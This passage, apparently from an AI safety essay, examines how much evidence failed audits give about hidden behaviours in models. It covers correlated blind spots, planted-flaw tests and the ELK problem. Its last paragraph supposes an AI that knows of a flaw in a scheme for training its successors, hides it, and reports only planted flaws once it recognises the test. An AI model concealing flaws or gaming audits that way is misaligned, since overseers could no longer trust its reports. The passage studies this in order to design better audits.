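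Copies of one model are also likely to share blind spots, which an average success rate can hide. When Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI investigator question models with hidden behaviours, it succeeded in 22.2% of its attempts on the hardest group, averaged over its tools. This could mean that the investigator catches each model about one time in five, in which case 16 independent attempts would miss a given model only about 2% of the time. But it could also mean that the investigator always catches about one model in five and never catches the others, in which case the 15 attempts after the first would add nothing.

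A single failed audit is stronger evidence of no hidden behaviour for some models than for others. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has no hidden behaviour. If the model is like the easiest group in the experiment, where the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time, a failed audit raises this to about 67%. If it is like the hardest group, a failed audit raises it only to about 56%. The developer usually won't know which group the model resembles, because that depends on how any hidden behaviour got there.

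Developers can measure how much a second breaker adds by planting flaws and recording which ones each breaker misses. If two breakers each miss 40% of the flaws and both miss the same 16%, they are behaving independently, since 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If they both miss the same 38%, the second adds little. In the example with a 10% chance of soundness, its failure to find a counterexample would raise confidence only from 22% to about 23%. This test covers only the kinds of flaws people know how to plant, so it can't reveal a blind spot that the breakers share with the experimenters.

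AI breakers also make the difference between a counterexample and a failed search more important. People can check a counterexample without trusting whoever found it, but a report that there are none is evidence only if the searcher would have reported any it found. Suppose developers ask a capable AI to examine a scheme for training its successors, and it replies that it found no flaws. They then have to work out whether it knows of a flaw that it hasn't mentioned, which is the problem ELK was meant to solve. They could plant flaws that the AI should easily notice and check whether it reports them, but an AI that recognised the test could report only the planted flaws.
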